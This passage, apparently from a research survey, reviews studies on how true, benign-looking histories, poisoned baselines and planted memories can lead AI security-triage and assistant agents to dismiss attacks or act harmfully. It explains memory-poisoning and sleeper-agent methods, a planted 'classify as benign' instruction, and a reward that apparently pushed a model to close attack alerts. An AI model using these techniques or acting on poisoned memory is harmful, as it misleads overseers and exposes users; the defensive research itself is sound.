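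The slow start changed what the monitor treated as normal traffic and raised the alarm threshold, which the monitor learned from the same weeks. The centroid model has a fixed radius, so a product that learns its own threshold may be easier to poison than that model's formulas suggest. However, the attackers in Khilar's experiments controlled between 14% and 50% of the accounts, far more than they would have in a large commercial service. That share is high for a pooled baseline, but not for the baseline of one stolen account.

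Studies of corporate logins mostly test whether behaviour analytics can detect attacks at all. Henshaw and Karmakar (2026), in *From Noise to Signal*, created 75 login scenarios in a small test network and used them to test a statistical anomaly detector from OpenSearch, a widely used search and monitoring platform. Although nobody had poisoned the detector, it missed 74.5% of the suspicious scenarios and caught 15% of the borderline ones. An intruder whose activity already falls below the detection threshold does not need to move the baseline.

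Poor detection can also make a tool look resistant to manipulation. *HBEE* (2026) reports on a simulated organisation in which language models played the employees, including a disloyal insider who adapted to avoid suspicion. The adaptation did not lower the insider's rank in a behaviour-analytics system, but that system was already no better than chance at identifying the insider. A convincing test of slow poisoning would first have to show that the detector catches the same attack when no poisoning precedes it.

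A poisoned baseline can affect a security agent even if nobody has tampered with the agent's memory. In *ProvAgent* (2026), a language-model analyst compares each suspicious program or file with examples of benign behaviour from a knowledge store. Its instructions call these examples "trustworthy context" and add that a difference from a similar item does not automatically indicate an attack. This is a reasonable way to avoid false alarms when the examples really are benign. But if Orrin's intruders had gradually increased their uploads, an agent working this way might find last week's uploads among its benign examples and conclude that tonight's was only slightly larger. If the baseline had moved far enough, there would be no alert for the agent to investigate.

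## What have experiments on language-model agents shown?

At Orrin, the baseline never moved far enough to hide the theft, so the upload raised an alert and the agent had to judge it. Researchers have tested parts of that judgement separately. Some had language models triage security alerts without any memory of earlier ones. Others let an attacker exploit an agent's memory, but those agents were personal assistants that handled email and payments.

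### Triage with no history at all

A staged history helps an attacker only if the agent would otherwise have caught the attack, and many agents would not have. ALERT-BENCH, the benchmark that Tsegai and colleagues built for the study described earlier, gives an agent one alert at a time. The simplest of the five existing methods tested, which allowed up to three searches and a single answer, did best but still dismissed 91 of the 225 attack alerts (40.4%). Methods that searched repeatedly, took a vote or reviewed their own answers missed more. The evidence was usually available, since 199 of the 225 alerts were escalated by at least one of the five methods.

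Tsegai and colleagues designed their own system, AIDA, in response to these failures. It divides the work among four roles. A strategist decides what to look for, an executor (ordinary software with no language model) runs the searches, and the strategist commits to a verdict. An adversary then sees the verdict and the evidence, but not the strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps. A judge then decides the case or orders another round of searches. It can escalate an alert only with concrete evidence of an attack, and can dismiss one only with positive evidence of a harmless cause or after a search thorough enough to justify closing it.

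With the same model and the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed seven of the attack alerts (3.1%). It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, and about 95% of those were real attacks. It searched about twice as many times before dismissing an alert as before escalating one, whereas the older methods searched roughly the same number of times in both cases.

The debate between the roles probably contributes less than these figures suggest. In a sample of 300 alerts, the strategist alone and the full team each missed four of 54 attacks, but the team raised one false alarm while the strategist raised five. In the main test, the judge overruled the strategist 31 times, each time correctly dismissing an alert that the strategist had mistakenly escalated.

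One of those reversals resembles Orrin's problem. The strategist suspected an attack because a user's mail account had logged in seven times in three minutes. The adversary objected that the records contained no failed logins and no logins from outside the internal network, and the judge correctly closed the alert. An adversary could make much the same argument for the contractor's account. The judge requires positive evidence of a harmless cause, and it could mistake seventy quiet nights for that evidence. AIDA has no memory of earlier alerts, so the study does not show whether it would make this mistake.

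Separate reviewers are also less useful when they all rely on the same records. Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA on 337 alerts from a second intrusion, which included password cracking and data theft. It caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts. For the one it missed, the strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in the logs and found only the original alert. The adversary and the judge both accepted the strategist's conclusion.

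The main test provides little evidence about patient intruders because 220 of its 225 attack alerts came from automated website scans that guessed page addresses or probed for known flaws. Models newer than GPT-4.1 may do better, but size does not predict which models do well. Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, matched GPT-4.1's results on the 300-alert sample, while four other open models, three of them much larger, did considerably worse.

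### What newer models miss

Canale used more recent models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 4, to triage alerts from a simulated company with 200 employees. In one test, the detection software found 39 of 73 attacks. Gemini 4 closed every alert for 12 of those 39, which removed them from the analysts' queue. Flash-Lite did the same for 17. False alarms fell from about 33 a day to about three. Planted instructions such as "classify as benign" rarely changed a verdict, so the cover stories described earlier were the more serious threat.

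Accurate information about employees helped detect attacks. The models could see each employee's role, usual hours and on-call duties. When Canale withheld this information from Flash-Lite, the share of attacks that reached an analyst fell from 30% to 21%, and false alarms did not decrease. A team that removed all context from its agent to guard against staged histories could therefore miss more attacks.

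Canale got much better results by limiting what the model could decide. In the recommended system, rare and severe warnings and alerts with a risk score of at least 0.9 go straight to analysts. The model may close the rest only if its stated confidence is at least 90%. Across three simulated periods, the system detected 127 attacks, of which 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's decision. Gemini 4 decided the other 25 and dismissed none of them. In three new periods, it dismissed four of 23.

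Closing one alert often failed to hide an attack because the attack had set off several. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that showed part of an attack, but in the first three periods every one of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. An attacker who wrote cover stories also failed to hide any of seven attacks from the full system. In two of those cases, the model closed the targeted alert, but another alert that the attacker could not alter stayed open. Orrin's theft might raise only one alert, for the upload, because after seventy similar sessions the account, tool and hour are no longer unusual.

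### Could Canale's attacker build a history?

None of the 56 experiments in Canale's index lets an attacker shape a baseline. The baselines learn for 12 hours before scoring starts and keep learning afterwards, so an attacker could in principle influence them. But the adaptive attacker only writes text into the events of the attack itself. The tests of language models cover just two days, and Canale does not score attacks that begin during the first 12 hours. The study shows that an attacker can make one event sound harmless, but it does not test whether weeks of good conduct would have the same effect.

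Two of its other experiments come closer. Canale's recommended software gives less weight to warnings that occur often. If a rule fires *f* times a day, a warning of strength *s* from that rule has the weight:

**s / (1 + f / 10)**

A rule that fires ten times a day has half its original weight, and one that fires 300 times a day has about 3%. When Canale tested the software with employees installing 300 new, harmless programs a day, the share of attacks using new malicious programs that it detected fell from 70% to 5%. Nobody staged the installations, but they made later attacks look ordinary, as an attacker would want. Orrin's intruders would find this hard to copy quietly, because one extra warning a night would reduce the rule's weight by only about 9%.

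The software also halves an account's accumulated risk every six hours. If the contractor's account takes one suspicious step each night, only a sixteenth of the risk from the first step remains by the second. Slower halving would preserve more of that risk, but when Canale lengthened the halving time from one hour to 24 hours, false alarms rose from about ten a day to 120. Canale recommends a separate detector for slow attacks.

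An agent can also learn from past cases through training. Canale trained a small open model on 1,208 labelled alerts, then tested it on 83 alerts from attack types excluded from the training data. Before training, the model closed all 83. It closed 36% of them after one pass through the training examples and 13% after two. Canale then tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good verdicts, on the one-pass version. In six runs, the share it closed rose to between 43% and 86%.

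The reward may have encouraged this. Closing a false alarm earned one point and closing an attack lost one. Sending an attack to an analyst earned half a point, while sending a false alarm earned nothing. If *p* is the probability that an alert is an attack, closing it earns 1 − 2*p* on average and sending it earns 0.5*p*, so closing earns more whenever *p* is below 40%. A model that had learned this incentive would close the alert in the earlier Bayesian example, which had a 9% chance of being an attack. Canale treats the explanation as a hypothesis because a fivefold penalty for closing attacks gave mixed results.

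### Harmless memories that excuse a later request

The agents in both triage studies had no earlier cases to remember, so the nearest evidence on the effect of memory comes from personal assistants. In *Beyond Similarity*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a user could make a harmful request seem legitimate by first giving an assistant harmless-looking background. The user mentions a hobby, role or project, which the assistant remembers, and later asks for something harmful that fits that background. For example, memories about wilderness survival could make a request about starting an uncontrolled fire look like a camping question.

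The researchers tried this with six models and four memory systems, including OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on its owner's computer. Without memory, the models complied with 3.1% of the harmful requests on average. With memory, they complied with 19% to 23% on average, depending on the system. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied with none of the requests without memory, but GPT-5.1 complied with 11% to 14% and Claude with 18% to 22% when they had it.

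This resembles a staged history because nothing in the memory looks like an attack, and the memory causes harm only when a related request arrives. Unlike the assistant, which stores what a user said about themselves, Orrin's agent stores what an account did, and logging in for seventy nights is harder than inventing a hobby.

Zhang and colleagues also found that true memories can mislead an agent even without an attack. In 105 test cases, an assistant had to choose settings for a tool, such as whether to keep logs, validate the result or ask for approval. Its memory contained personal traits, such as impatience, that should not have affected those choices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed seriously from the appropriate settings in 23% of cases without memory and in 77% to 91% with it. The effect was weaker in GPT-5.1, where the rate rose from 29% to between 37% and 49%. Another language model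 graded the answers, so the exact rates depend partly on its judgement.

This is probably the study's most relevant result for Orrin. The note that the contractor may work at night is true, and it may also be true that a user is impatient. The danger is that the agent uses a true statement to justify a decision that the statement doesn't support.

### MemGate, a filter on what the agent recalls

As a defence, Zhang and colleagues propose MemGate, a small neural network placed between the memory store and the language model. Ordinary retrieval turns the request and each memory into lists of numbers and favours memories whose lists point in a similar direction to the request's. MemGate adjusts the comparison by reducing parts of the memory's list that it has learned to distrust for that kind of request. If **q** represents the request, **m** the memory and **g** a list of multipliers between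 zero and one, the new score is:

**similarity(q, g × m)**

MemGate multiplies each number in the list separately, using new multipliers for every pair of request and memory, then ranks the memories by their new scores. The researchers trained it on 1,640 artificial examples, each pairing a request with one suitable memory and one unsuitable one. Training penalized it for suppressing the suitable memories.

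With GPT-4o-mini and OpenClaw, MemGate reduced the agent's compliance with harmful requests from 16.8% to 4.4%, close to the 2.5% rate without memory. The agent's score on a test of useful recall rose slightly, from 38.9 to 40.8. MemGate helped much less in tool settings, where failures fell from 62.9% to 54.3%, compared with 48.6% without memory.

A gate like this might help Orrin if somebody trained it on suitable examples. It could learn to give little weight to a note about status checks when judging an upload. But its only inputs are the alert and the memory, so it can't identify who is using the account.

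### An invented refund habit

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, connected OpenClaw to a live Gmail account, files on a computer and the payment service Stripe in test mode. In one attack, they had the agent record an invented habit of issuing refunds in its memory. In a later session, they asked for "the usual refund pass", and the agent refunded a batch of charges without asking for confirmation. Without the memory entry, it treated the refunds as a significant step and asked first.

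Orrin's agent might make a similar mistake, because in both cases a record of routine activity makes a harmful action look routine. But the refund habit never existed, so an agent that checked the payment records would have found no earlier refunds of this kind, whereas the contractor's logs would confirm all seventy sessions.

The refund attack was one of 12 scenarios, which also included deleting files and leaking private documents. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation. They planted false information either in the agent's permanent memory file or earlier in the same conversation. They measured separately how often the agent wrote the false entry to its file and how often it acted on an entry already there.

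| Model | Harmful action, nothing planted | Harmful action, false information planted | Entry written to the memory file | Harmful action once the entry was in the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 89.2% | 100% | 98.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 83.3% | 98.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 80.8% | 100% | 85.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 44.2% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 was the hardest to fool, partly because it refused to write a quarter of the false entries. Once an entry was in the file, however, the model acted on it four times out of five. The last column is more relevant to a staged history, because at Orrin an honest analyst has already written the note.

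In another scenario, the researchers planted their own web address in the owner's profile as a backup location. When they later asked the agent to copy its settings to the backup, it uploaded secret access keys there. The agent still recognised that the keys were sensitive, but it considered the destination authorised. An agent could reason the same way about the catalogue domain if its memory lists the domain as a supplier's site, even though that note doesn't cover sending design drawings there.

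Some defences helped considerably. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, adding facts such as "refunds are irreversible" to the agent's memory reduced the success rate of attacks that planted false information from 89.2% to 35.8%. A checklist the agent had to consult before acting reduced it to 17.5%. The checklist probably worked better because it made the agent examine the action itself, whatever its memory suggested.

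When Wang and colleagues told the agent to wait for its owner's approval before changing its memory or profile files, it wrote 5% of the malicious entries, down from 87%. But the instruction also blocked legitimate updates, such as a note about a refund policy. Every model had accepted all of these without the instruction, and none accepted more than 13.2% with it.

Wang and colleagues tested one agent with scenarios they wrote by hand, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. A triage agent also has a different job from an assistant that issues refunds. But the effect appeared in all four models, so it is unlikely to result from one company's training.

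### What gets into memory

An attacker has to get false content into the agent's memory, and the agent has to retrieve it later. Wang and colleagues note that Dong and colleagues' 2025 MINJA attack showed that an attacker can insert memories using only queries, without direct access to the memory store.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) studied the storage step more systematically. Its benchmark, MPBench, hides hostile content in web pages, documents, emails and other material an agent reads during ordinary work. An attack counts as successful if it leaves the attacker's entry, or a paraphrase of it, in memory. The average success rate across two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, was about 50%. Agents that stored and retrieved information more readily were easier to exploit.

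Some attacks on an agent's memory contain an explicit command to remember something, which a filter can look for, while others only state a plausible fact. In false precedent insertion, the attacker writes a fake record of a successful past task in the format the agent uses for its own experience. The agent stores the record and later repeats the procedure. Dash and colleagues found that defences against injected instructions did not fully cover attacks on memory, because some of the hostile content looks just like legitimate information.

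An attacker who never plants anything false could also exploit two ways that agents form memories. Some agents summarise their recent work when they run out of space, and the model is more likely to keep content that recurs, as it would across seventy similar sessions, because it treats repetition as a sign of importance. Other agents turn a completed task into a reusable procedure, then treat each later run without an error as confirmation that the procedure works. If Orrin's agent wrote a procedure for closing the contractor's alerts, each night without an error would seem to confirm it.

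### The test that is missing

| Study | Agent's task | What it remembered | How the attacker prepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsegai and colleagues | Security alerts | No earlier alerts | No preparation aimed at the agent |
| Canale | Security alerts | User records, but no earlier verdicts | Cover stories in the attack's own events |
| Zhang and colleagues | Personal assistance | Harmless-looking background | Conversation with the assistant |
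| Wang and colleagues | Email, payments and files | Invented habits and contacts | False entries |
| Dash and colleagues | Personal assistance | Facts, precedents and procedures | Hostile content in material the agent read |
| Orrin's case | Security alerts | True records of harmless sessions | Seventy nights of good conduct |

None of these studies gives a security agent a series of true, harmless cases and then presents it with an attack by the same entity. The refund experiment by Yao and colleagues, described earlier, used several near-identical past decisions, but the researchers supplied the approvals and the task did not involve security. Other researchers have tested trust scores against participants who behave well before turning hostile, but a score is much simpler than an agent that reads its old cases.

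Results on planted content may overstate the danger of a staged history. Wang and colleagues could write the refund habit to fit the request they planned to make. Orrin's intruders must rely on what the analyst wrote, and a careful analyst might have approved only status checks. A true record can also expose a change in behaviour. None of the seventy sessions involved an upload, so an upload could stand out.

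The same results could also understate the danger. The refund attack depended on one invented habit, which an agent might refuse to store. Orrin's agent, by contrast, may have forty real cases, and checking them against the session logs would only make it more confident.

A triage agent might be more suspicious than an assistant because its job is to look for attacks rather than carry out requests. The triage studies give this idea only limited support, because their models dismissed many attacks even without a record of good behavior to influence them. As with slow poisoning, the missing test therefore needs an agent that catches the theft when it has no record of the contractor, and must then judge the same theft after seventy quiet nights.

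## Do trust scores that rise with good conduct help?

Some researchers have proposed that the memory system keep a trust score for every source, such as an agent, an account or a website. Good conduct raises the score and bad conduct lowers it. The system gives less weight to memories from sources with low scores, or refuses to store them. This defence seems well suited to an attacker who behaves well at first and then turns bad. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) argues that such an attacker will still reveal itself after the switch, because its violations add up.

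A system can also score the memories themselves. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) gives each entry a trust score, lowers it as the entry ages and filters out low-scoring entries at retrieval. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) warns that an attacker can game scores based on an entry's content by wording a false entry confidently. It proposes capping each entry's score at the level of trust in its origin. This should help against planted text. But at Orrin, an honest analyst wrote the note about the contractor, so a cap based on the author's record would leave the note with a high score.

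A score for the contractor's account would be more useful, provided it fell before the attackers had done much damage.

### The arithmetic of the Beta score

Three of the systems that researchers tested in 2026 use versions of the Beta score, which Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed for online marketplaces. In its simplest form, it is:

**score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)**

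A source with no history scores 0.5, and a source with seven good events and one bad event scores 0.8. The score estimates the probability that the next event will be good, assuming that this probability is unknown but constant, like that of a bent coin landing heads. An attacker with a staged history violates this assumption by deciding when the probability changes.

After 100 good events, the score is 101/102, or 0.99. It then takes 100 bad events to bring the score down to 0.5, so an attacker with a long good record can misbehave for a long time.

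Jøsang and Ismail's remedy is to discount old events. If each new event reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 10%, the total weight can never exceed ten (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on). The score therefore cannot rise above 11/12, or about 0.92, and seven bad events in a row push it below 0.5. But bad events are discounted just as fast, so a source with only bad events in its history needs just seven good ones to get back above 0.5.

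Another option is to count bad events more heavily than good ones.

| Scoring rule | Score after 100 good events | After one bad event | Bad events needed to reach 0.5 or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| All events count equally | 0.99 | 0.98 | 100 |
| Each event discounts older ones by 10% | 0.92 | 0.83 | 7 |
| Bad events count ten times as much | 0.99 | 0.90 | 10 |

None of these rules would stop an attack that needs only one event. With equal weights, the contractor's account has a score of 0.99 after seventy quiet nights, and the theft lowers it to 0.97. The score drops only if somebody recognises the theft. If the agent closes the alert as a false alarm, the system counts the theft as another good night and raises the score slightly.

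### Small favours before a large fraud

Jøsang and Ismail note that reputation can be "cashed in" through a single fraud with a high gain. They describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of the men had earned good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just before paying.

To limit this, Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to feedback on valuable transactions, so that a seller cannot build a strong rating from trivial ones. If Orrin counted each status check as one hundredth of an event, seventy of them would raise the account's score only from 0.5 to 0.63. The firm would have to set those weights in advance, though, and an intruder could look for harmless actions that the firm had weighted too heavily.

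A scoring system can also carry trust from one kind of work to another. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) examines groups of agents in which a router assigns each task to the agent with the best record for that skill. When an agent has little record in one skill, the system borrows evidence from its other skills. Suppose an attacker has completed *B* easy tasks with an average score of *o*, has never tried the target skill, and the system gives borrowed evidence a weight of *β*. The estimate for the target skill is then:

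**(β × B × o) / (β × B) = o**

The number of easy tasks cancels out, so one helps the attacker as much as many. In the test, one fabricated note-taking task was enough for the attacker to win the phone tasks, and 24 gave it no further advantage. Limiting how fast an agent can earn trust would not help in this case. Orrin's intruders would benefit in the same way if a score earned through status checks also applied to uploads.

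### How long sleepers kept their trust

*SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a memory store that several AI agents share on one computer. If an agent's trust score falls below 0.3, the system stops it from writing or deleting memories. In a simulation, each agent carried out 200 operations. Agents that poisoned the memory from the start ended at 0.048, while honest agents scored about 0.95. A "sleeper" agent behaved normally for 100 operations and then began to write contradictory entries, after which its score fell from 0.902 to 0.249.

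That final score is low enough to block the sleeper, but the block may have come late. Bhardwaj does not report when the score fell below 0.3, but we can estimate it from the scores at the start and end of the attack. In a Beta score, the ratio of bad evidence to good is (1 − score) / score. This ratio is 0.11 at the start of the attack, 2.33 at the blocking threshold and 3.02 at the end. If every bad write added the same amount of bad evidence, the sleeper would have made about 77 of its 100 bad writes before the block.

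Each memory also stores its author's score at the time of writing. On the same estimate, the sleeper's first ten false entries would carry scores above 0.7, so a filter that relied on the stored scores would probably let them through. The sleeper in this test was also fairly easy to notice because its entries contradicted earlier ones, whereas an upload to a known supplier's site contradicts nothing in Orrin's memory.

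*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence for teams of agents that write software together. A small model first screens every instruction sent between agents. If an instruction looks doubtful, a jury of other agents votes on it, with more weight given to agents with higher trust scores. The result updates the sender's Beta score, and bad results count far more than good ones. When the score falls below 0.3, the system replaces the agent with a fresh copy that has none of its memory.

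In a case study of 100 turns, a sleeper mixed 20 attacks with ordinary work. Its trust score dropped at turns 7 and 34, recovering somewhat each time. The system replaced the agent at turn 69, which was 62 turns after the first drop. Li and colleagues write that one clearly malicious act can make trust collapse, but this did not happen in their example. The attacks also began so early that the sleeper had hardly any good record.

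The long delay did less harm than it might have, because DynaTrust also checks each instruction separately. Across 20 combinations of model and agent framework, these checks blocked about 80% of attacks on average without trust scores. Adding the scores raised the average to about 92% and reduced false alarms from 6.6% to just over 2%.

The study also shows why a team might not want to act on the first bad event. A version that removed an agent after a single failed check blocked 94.8% of attacks, slightly more than DynaTrust. But it wrongly flagged 15.3% of harmless tasks, and the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 85.4% to 66.5%, compared with 84.9% under DynaTrust. A score lets a system tolerate language models' unintentional mistakes, but an attacker can exploit the same tolerance.

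### An attacker who passes the test

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) tested trust scores against an attacker that deliberately earned a good one. Groups of agents discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds while one member, the attacker, argued for a wrong answer. Before the discussions, the system gave every agent ten warm-up questions with known answers and set each agent's trust score to the square of its accuracy, so an agent that got 80% right received 0.64. The other agents saw the sender's score next to each message and had instructions to favour the answers of trusted members.

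The scores worked well when the attacker gave wrong answers during the warm-up as well as after it. When the attacker answered the warm-up questions correctly and lied only afterwards, the scores made the group easier to mislead than having no scores. The table shows how often honest agents who began with the right answer ended with a wrong one.

| Model | No trust scores | Scores frozen after the warm-up | Scores updated after the warm-up |
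|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3 235B | 22% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10% | 46% | 17% |

For the last column, the system kept checking answers on a random 20% of questions, so the attacker could not predict which lies would count against it. This undid much of the damage, but with three of the five models the group still did worse than it had without scores. The results are averages over whole runs, so they do not show how quickly trust fell. At that rate of checking, an attacker would answer four questions on average before the first check.

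Abedini and colleagues describe their attacker as a worst case because it knew when the warm-up took place. Orrin's intruders don't need to know this, because they choose the night of the switch and everything before it serves as their warm-up. The random checks also depend on questions whose answers the system already knows. Orrin could check whether the contractor's reports on its machines were accurate, but the intruders could make sure that they were, and an accurate report would not reveal who had written it.

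### When a filter removes the evidence

In *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026) built and tested Cairn, a service that lets agents from different organisations rate the tools, data sources and other agents they use. Cairn uses a Beta score in which a rating loses half its weight every three days. It pulls the score towards 0.5 when there is little evidence, and reports a confidence level for the score.

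One clear benefit of the rapid forgetting is that a domain or tool gains nothing from sitting idle, because only fresh reports keep a score high. A source that receives one perfect rating a night reaches 0.71 after two weeks and 0.72 after ten weeks, so the extra eight weeks add almost nothing. If the next rating is the worst possible, the score falls to about 0.63, which is still better than an unrated source's score.

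In simulations, Chard and colleagues included agents that answered correctly for a while and then always gave wrong answers. The system detected 95% of them before the simulation ended, and the rest when it ran for longer. The paper does not report how many wrong answers these agents gave before they were detected. Once other agents stopped using a flagged agent, its bad ratings lost their weight, its score drifted back towards neutral, and it received work again until new victims reported it.

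The researchers also varied how agents chose which peers to ask. They measured detection of persistent liars with F1, which is 1 when a system catches every liar and accuses nobody else. F1 was 1.00 when agents chose at random, 0.94 when they favoured peers with higher scores but sometimes tried others, and 0.07 when a hard filter allowed only peers with a score of at least 0.5 and sufficient confidence. The filter stopped agents from using low-rated peers, so no new ratings arrived to confirm that those peers were lying.

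The filter also kept work away from the liars, so that result does not mean it let them do more damage. But it left the system unable to tell a liar from a stranger. A security team could have a similar problem if its agent skipped the investigation of trusted accounts, because the agent would then collect no new evidence that could change their scores.

Agents may also fail to find existing bad reports. When Chard and colleagues searched Cairn's real records by describing a task, the right tool or data source appeared in the top five results 72% of the time if its reviews were mostly good or mixed, but only 34% of the time if they were mostly bad. Reviewers who describe a failure tend to use words less similar to the task description. Chard and colleagues conclude that an agent should not treat a missing warning as a sign of safety.

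A shared score can still protect later targets. If the owners of the catalogue site robbed one firm and that firm reported it, other firms' agents could avoid the site. This would not help the first firm, or any others robbed on the same night. A shared score also works only if most raters are honest. In the simulations, false accusations did almost no harm while the accusers were a minority, but when accusers made up close to half of all raters, they ruined nearly every honest agent's score. *MiniRep* (2026), a reputation system for agents that debate answers, limits the influence of groups of agents that run on the same model, which should make a dishonest majority harder to build.

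### On-off attacks

Researchers who study sensor networks have dealt with these problems for years. In an on-off attack, a captured sensor alternates between good and bad conduct so that it stays trusted while it misbehaves, as *On-Off Attacks Mitigation against Trust Systems in Wireless Sensor Networks* explains. The Beta score is easy to exploit this way. With a 10% discount, an attacker who does two good things for every bad one never falls below 0.6, so a system that blocks sources below 0.5 would never block this attacker.

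Making trust harder to regain would limit the attack, but it would also penalize sensors with temporary faults. Chae, DiPippo and Sun (2015), in *Trust management for defending on-off attacks*, found weaknesses in existing schemes for restoring trust and designed one to distinguish temporary errors from disguised malicious behavior. This is feasible when misconduct forms a pattern over time, which a single theft does not.

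An attacker can also behave well toward some observers and badly toward others. Li, Meng and Kwok (2018), in *Investigating the Influence of Special On–Off Attacks*, studied intrusion detectors that test one another by sending alarms whose severity the sender already knows. Their malicious detector answered truthfully to a central detector and four partners but lied to the other two partners. In simulation, its trust value settled between 0.81 and 0.82, just above the threshold of 0.8, so its false reports still counted. This happened even though the system discounted old events and required a long period of good conduct before granting a high score.

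### Cheap names and stolen ones

Jøsang and Ismail assumed that nobody could change identity. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analysed what happens when anyone can. In their model, strangers meet at random and each can cooperate or cheat. The history of every name is public, but players can change names freely. If everyone trusted newcomers, a cheat could return under another name. Cooperation survives if established players treat newcomers badly for a while, so that starting again puts a player at a disadvantage. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying dues" and prove that when a few players are malicious or make occasional mistakes, no other stable arrangement produces substantially more cooperation.

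An attacker can satisfy a waiting period for new domains by staging a benign history. The wait deters an attacker who would have to repeat it after every fraud, but one who can age fifty domains at once completes the wait for all of them during the same months.

The model also assumes that players do not know when they will leave, so they always have a reputation to protect. An attacker who plans one theft knows when that reputation will stop being useful. Language models seem to recognise the incentive to cheat at that point, even without prompting. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) had them act as sellers in a simulated market where reputation was the only safeguard. Every seller planned to cheat at the end, but plans to exploit other weaknesses in the system were much less common.

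Friedman and Resnick suggest two remedies: an entry fee for each new name, and an identifier that each person can obtain only once in a given setting. A high enough fee would make a stock of aged domains expensive, but would also shut out some honest newcomers. A single identifier per person would prevent a known cheat from starting again under a new name. Neither would protect the contractor's account, which has the reverse problem. Two parties are using one name, so the intruders can use the trust that the contractor earned.

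## Which designs stop a good record from covering an attack?

Trust scores cannot distinguish the contractor from the intruders, but Orrin can still limit how much activity is excused because of a good record. Six designs do this by restricting what enters memory, what each entry covers, or when the agent may rely on it. Researchers have tested parts of these designs, mostly against planted text and on agents that do not triage alerts.

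### What published defences keep out

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) planted false information in personal assistants' memory through emails and calendar invitations. About 98% of the planted entries reached memory, and the assistants acted on about 60%. Their defence, AM-Sentry, checks information twice. Before storage, a model scores each candidate memory on points such as its source and whether it could redirect the agent, and ordinary software turns the scores into a decision. At retrieval, another check drops memories that contain instructions or unverifiable claims from outsiders.

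The strictest version admitted about 15% of the planted entries on three of the four models, but 77% on Llama 3.1 8B. With the retrieval check added, 20% of attacks succeeded on Llama and fewer than 12% on the other three models. On normal work, a score for how closely answers matched the correct ones typically fell by only 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Torres and colleagues did not test attackers who knew about the defence.

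The week-three note at Orrin would probably pass. A milder version of AM-Sentry calculates a memory's danger as:

**danger = type × (1 − origin)**

The type score is highest for instructions, and the origin score is 1 for anything the user stated. An analyst's note therefore has a danger score of zero, whatever it permits.

Filters that read only the content have a more basic limit, because harmful entries can contain nothing suspicious. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, added plain false statements to an agent's memory until they made up 1.2% of it, and the agent's accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. A filter that caught 83% of hidden instructions in another test rejected none of the 360 false statements, because nothing in their wording showed that they were false. Orrin's entries are true, so a content filter has even less to detect. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that the hardest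 memories to stop are those that do harm only in combination or after a later trigger, as the contractor's record does.

*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested a defence that tracks where each memory came from. A simulated office assistant paid invoices and sent reports over 60 sessions while reading documents that contained planted details. In one version, the model saw a label marking each memory as trusted or untrusted. In another, ordinary software also stopped untrusted memories from starting an action unless the user confirmed it.

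| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Even when nobody attacked, enforcement reduced the share of ordinary requests completed without involving the user, from between 89% and 100%, depending on the model, to 86% for every model. Each legitimate fact from outside, such as a supplier's new bank account, required one exchange with the user. The planted texts were simple and did not adapt to the defence, so a determined attacker might do better.

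Defences that depend on the model following instructions are less reliable. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that carefully worded instructions cut planted entries to almost zero on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, but protected other models poorly and failed against attackers who adapted.

In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) ran four defences on ordinary conversations with no attacker. The defences used at most 4.5% more tokens (the units of text that models process) and caused no detectable loss of accuracy. But a filter that judged memories at retrieval withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions, and an audit of 50 sampled removals found good reason for only 2. At Orrin, such a filter might wrongly remove the memory of the old theft.

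These defences are worth having against planted entries. But Orrin's entries come from an honest analyst and accurate logs, so protecting it requires limits on how it uses true records.

### Notes that cover only what the analyst checked

An analyst who clears an alert has checked one event, but a note such as "Emily Eaton is approved to run certutil" covers every future use of the program by her account. A narrower note states the entity, action, target, purpose and operator (the person actually at the keyboard). It also needs an end date.

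| Field | Original note | Rewritten note |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Emily Eaton | Emily Eaton's account |
| Action | Runs certutil | Uses certutil to install a renewed certificate |
| Target | Not stated | The company's public web server |
| Purpose | Not stated | The yearly renewal, under an approved change request |
| Operator | Presumably Eaton | Eaton, on her work laptop, after signing in with her security key |
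| Valid | No end date | 1 to 31 March |

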